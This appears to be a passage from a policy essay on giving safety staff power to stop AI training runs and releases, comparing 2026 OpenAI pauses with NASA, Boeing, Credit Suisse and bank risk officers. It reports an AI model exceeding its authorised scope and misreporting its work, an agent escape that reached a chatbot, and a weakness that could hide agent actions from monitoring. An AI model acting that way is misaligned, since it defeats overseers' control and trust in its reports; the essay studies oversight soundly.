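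OpenAI resumed training on October 1 but didn't announce this until October 23, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research had reported other weaknesses from an earlier review, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organizations it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. An outside supervisor of the kind Rosenbacke and colleagues propose might have affected the restart more than the pause.

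### The model OpenAI didn't release

Eight days after the escape, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told *The Wall Street Journal* that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. OpenAI did not say publicly which two, but it faulted the model for exceeding its authorised scope and misreporting its own work. No accident involving Astra had forced the decision, and a different agent had reached the chatbot.

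NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) attributes the delay to concerns voiced by OpenAI's researchers. If that is right, this is the clearest case so far of safety staff who had no veto changing a major release, and it supports the view that good advice can be enough.

But the circumstances were unusually favourable. OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra on the market, so it could keep selling that model while it fixed the newer one. NPR points out that the announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, when the industry was under pressure to show restraint. OpenAI's executives might have treated the same test results differently without that pressure, or if a competitor had just overtaken them.

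We also know only about the stops that companies announced. If executives rejected advice to stop another run or release in 2026 and nothing went wrong, outsiders would probably never have heard about it. Without those cases, nobody can say how often companies stopped when a stop was justified.

### NASA after *Columbia*

Other industries have tried giving technical staff a formal power to say no. NASA did so after losing a second space shuttle, *Columbia*, which broke up as it returned to Earth on February 1, 2003, killing all seven people on board. At launch, a piece of foam from the fuel tank had struck the wing. Engineers wanted images of the damage while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers did not pursue their requests.

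The accident investigators found that the managers responsible for the shuttle's schedule and budget could also waive its technical requirements. They recommended an independent technical authority that would control those requirements and have to approve any waiver. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost.

NASA created an independent technical authority, then reorganised it within a couple of years so that it ran through the engineering departments of the agency's centres. Specialists in engineering, safety and health now each have their own line of authority, separate from project managers. Someone who disagrees with a decision can take a formal dissent all the way to the agency's head.

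In June 2006 NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both opposed the next shuttle launch because foam might again break off the tank. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them and explained publicly why he accepted the risk. The two officials put their objections in writing but did not appeal, since the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle, and the flight returned safely. In practice this authority was closer to the fifth rung than to the sixth, but everyone knew who had objected and who had decided. After *Challenger*, by contrast, investigators found that the officials who approved the launch had never heard the engineers' objection.

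NASA flew 22 shuttle missions after *Columbia* without losing another crew, but this is weak evidence that safety had improved. It had lost two shuttles in the first 113 missions, and at that rate the chance of 22 safe flights in a row was about 68%.

NASA made a more cautious decision in 2024, after Boeing's Starliner capsule had thruster failures and helium leaks on its way to the space station. Boeing argued that the two astronauts could safely return in the capsule, but NASA brought it back empty, and it landed without serious trouble. Bill Nelson, NASA's head at the time, linked the decision to the lessons of the two lost shuttles. A risky flight can still end safely, so the landing doesn't prove that the decision was wrong, but it does show why people who stop things rarely get credit for it.

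### Boeing's inspectors

Boeing's experience is less encouraging. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, has too few staff to check every part of a design, so it lets some employees of manufacturers approve parts of it on its behalf. A congressional committee reported in 2020 that about 45 FAA officials oversaw about 1,500 of these employees at Boeing. The employees could withhold approval, but Boeing paid and managed them.

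The Boeing 737 MAX had software that could push the aircraft's nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. The software contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people. Years earlier, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly, and had judged the result catastrophic. The committee found that several employees with delegated authority knew about this test but did not tell the FAA.

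In a 2016 survey of Boeing employees who did certification work on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration, 39% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure, and 29% feared the consequences of reporting it. Congress strengthened protections for these employees in 2020. In 2024, an expert panel found that there were fewer opportunities for retaliation, but that Boeing still had some influence over these employees through pay and layoff order. An AI company that gave its own employees a veto would face the same problem.

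The FAA did not use its own power to ground the 737 MAX in time either. In December 2018, after the first crash, its analysts estimated that without a fix the aircraft would have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency warned pilots but let airlines keep flying the aircraft while Boeing worked on the software. It grounded the aircraft only after the second crash, after many other countries had already done so.

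### Credit Suisse and the risk officers

FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, was more independent of the companies it supervised, but it also struggled. Between 2018 and 2022 it carried out 108 on-site reviews at Credit Suisse and recorded 382 problems that the bank had to fix, 113 of which it rated as high or critical risks. It also completed 11 formal enforcement proceedings against the bank from 2012 onwards. Customers still lost confidence in Credit Suisse, and in March 2023 the Swiss authorities arranged the bank's emergency sale to its rival UBS.

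FINMA could order changes, ban individuals from senior posts and, in extreme cases, withdraw a bank's licence, but it could not impose fines. Withdrawing the licence of a bank with more than 500 billion francs in assets might have caused the crisis FINMA wanted to prevent. FINMA's own review asked for the power to fine banks and for rules to hold individual managers responsible. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry mainly blamed the bank's leaders, but it also criticised FINMA for relaxing the bank's capital requirements in 2017.

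An AI regulator whose only strong power was to close a company would probably hesitate in the same way. It would be more likely to act if it could stop a single training run or remove a model's access to certain tools.

*Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2013) covers more banks. It studied just over 70 of the largest listed American banking groups from 1995 to 2010, using an index of how strong each one's risk management was. A bank scored higher if its chief risk officer was a senior executive, if she was among the bank's five best-paid people, and if her pay was close to the chief executive's. The index also covered how experienced the directors on the bank's risk committee were and how often the committee met.

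Banks that scored higher before the 2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans during it and smaller losses on their worst days on the stock market. Over the whole period, a higher score in one year was associated with smaller worst-day losses in the next.

It is hard to tell whether the risk officer's status caused the better loans. A bank with cautious directors may pay its risk officer well and also avoid reckless loans, and those loans would have been sound whatever her rank. Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank with itself over time, which removes differences between banks that stay constant. But if new directors made a bank more cautious in every respect, the risk officer's status and the quality of the bank's loans would still improve together.

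The index also measures an officer's standing, so it would give the same score to one who could block a trade and one whose colleagues merely took her advice seriously. The study is therefore a good reason for AI companies to make their head of safety a senior, well-paid executive, but it doesn't show that she needs the power to stop a release.

### What a veto costs

A veto can cause delays and false alarms, and the people who hold it may also make defensive decisions to protect themselves. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this to a surgeon who keeps his patients' death rate low by refusing to operate on the sickest. They suggest judging each decision by whether people disclosed the evidence and answered warnings in writing, rather than by how it turned out.

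Competitors who don't stop are a harder problem. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that a company that pauses alone could lose years of work and leave the world no safer. Anthropic gave much the same reason for dropping its pledge. Rosenbacke and colleagues also cite an estimate that Anthropic had signed agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in eleven months, and a company with commitments that large can't easily pause.

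This argument is strongest against long pauses. In August OpenAI paused while Anthropic said it didn't need to, and OpenAI still began releasing Astra within weeks. The September pause lasted 11 days. Pauses this short probably have little effect on a company's competitive position, so fear of competitors is a poor reason to deny staff the power to impose them, though it is a better reason to coordinate long pauses.

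### How to limit the damage

The easiest protection is to publish a short list of what someone with the power to stop work can stop, so that she can't hold up ordinary work. But the list has to include actions small enough that she will dare to stop them, or she may end up in FINMA's position.

Time limits also help, but their effect depends on what happens when they run out. Managers can wait out a hold that expires, but they have a reason to investigate quickly if work stays paused until someone shows it is safe. OpenAI's 30-minute rule works the second way, which suits a suspected break-in. A hold that expires after a few days may suit a disputed release better, as long as the directors hear about the dispute before the hold expires.

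A company can also decide in advance what will trigger a stop, as stock exchanges do. American exchanges halt trading for 15 minutes if the main share index falls 7% in a day, which happened four times in March 2020. The halt is automatic, so it doesn't depend on anyone having the courage to order it. But people may try to get ahead of a known threshold or avoid reaching it. China introduced a similar rule in January 2016 and suspended it within a week, partly because investors seemed to be rushing to sell before the halt. Developers might likewise split one large training run into several smaller ones to stay under a limit.

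Written overrides worked reasonably well at NASA in 2006, and they keep a mistaken objection from blocking a release for long.

An appeal to an independent panel does more to reduce delays from mistaken vetoes, but it lets some dangerous releases through. Over 100 planned releases, the safety engineer from the earlier example rightly objects to 4 dangerous ones and mistakenly objects to 9.5 sound ones. If each mistaken veto delays a release by 60 days, the total delay is 570 days. Now suppose a panel hears every case within five days, while the release waits, and overturns 80% of her mistaken objections. The total delay falls to 152 days, because 7.6 sound releases wait five days and 1.9 wait 60.

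If the panel also wrongly overturns 10% of her good objections, an extra 0.4 dangerous releases go ahead. The appeal is then worth having unless one dangerous release does more harm than delaying sound releases by a total of about 1,045 days. For most products it would do much less harm than that, but for a model that could help to kill thousands of people it would probably do more. In that case the company should either do without the appeal or let the panel overturn a stop only on very strong evidence.

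### Drills and second opinions

Companies could learn a lot from drills about how staff use the power to stop a training run. Suppose OpenAI staged 40 suspicious events over several months without telling the staff on call. Half would be real sandbox breaches, made harmless by design, and half would only look like breaches. On randomly chosen shifts, the person on call could stop a run alone, and on the others she would need a manager's approval.

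If staff who could act alone stopped 9 of their 10 real breaches within ten minutes, while the others stopped 6 within an hour, the power to act alone would clearly be having an effect. The company would also have to count how many harmless runs each group stopped. Even a single drill would show whether the time to stop a run had fallen from two and a half hours in September to under 30 minutes.

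Release decisions are harder to study, because no one sees how an unreleased model would have behaved in use. OpenAI could still have outside evaluators test GPT-6.1 Astra alongside several models it did release, including any that its safety staff had opposed, without telling them which was which. If the evaluators rated the unreleased model clearly worse on staying within scope and reporting honestly, OpenAI's bar for release reflected a real difference between the models. If they rated a released model just as badly, they should ask who approved it and whether anyone had objected.
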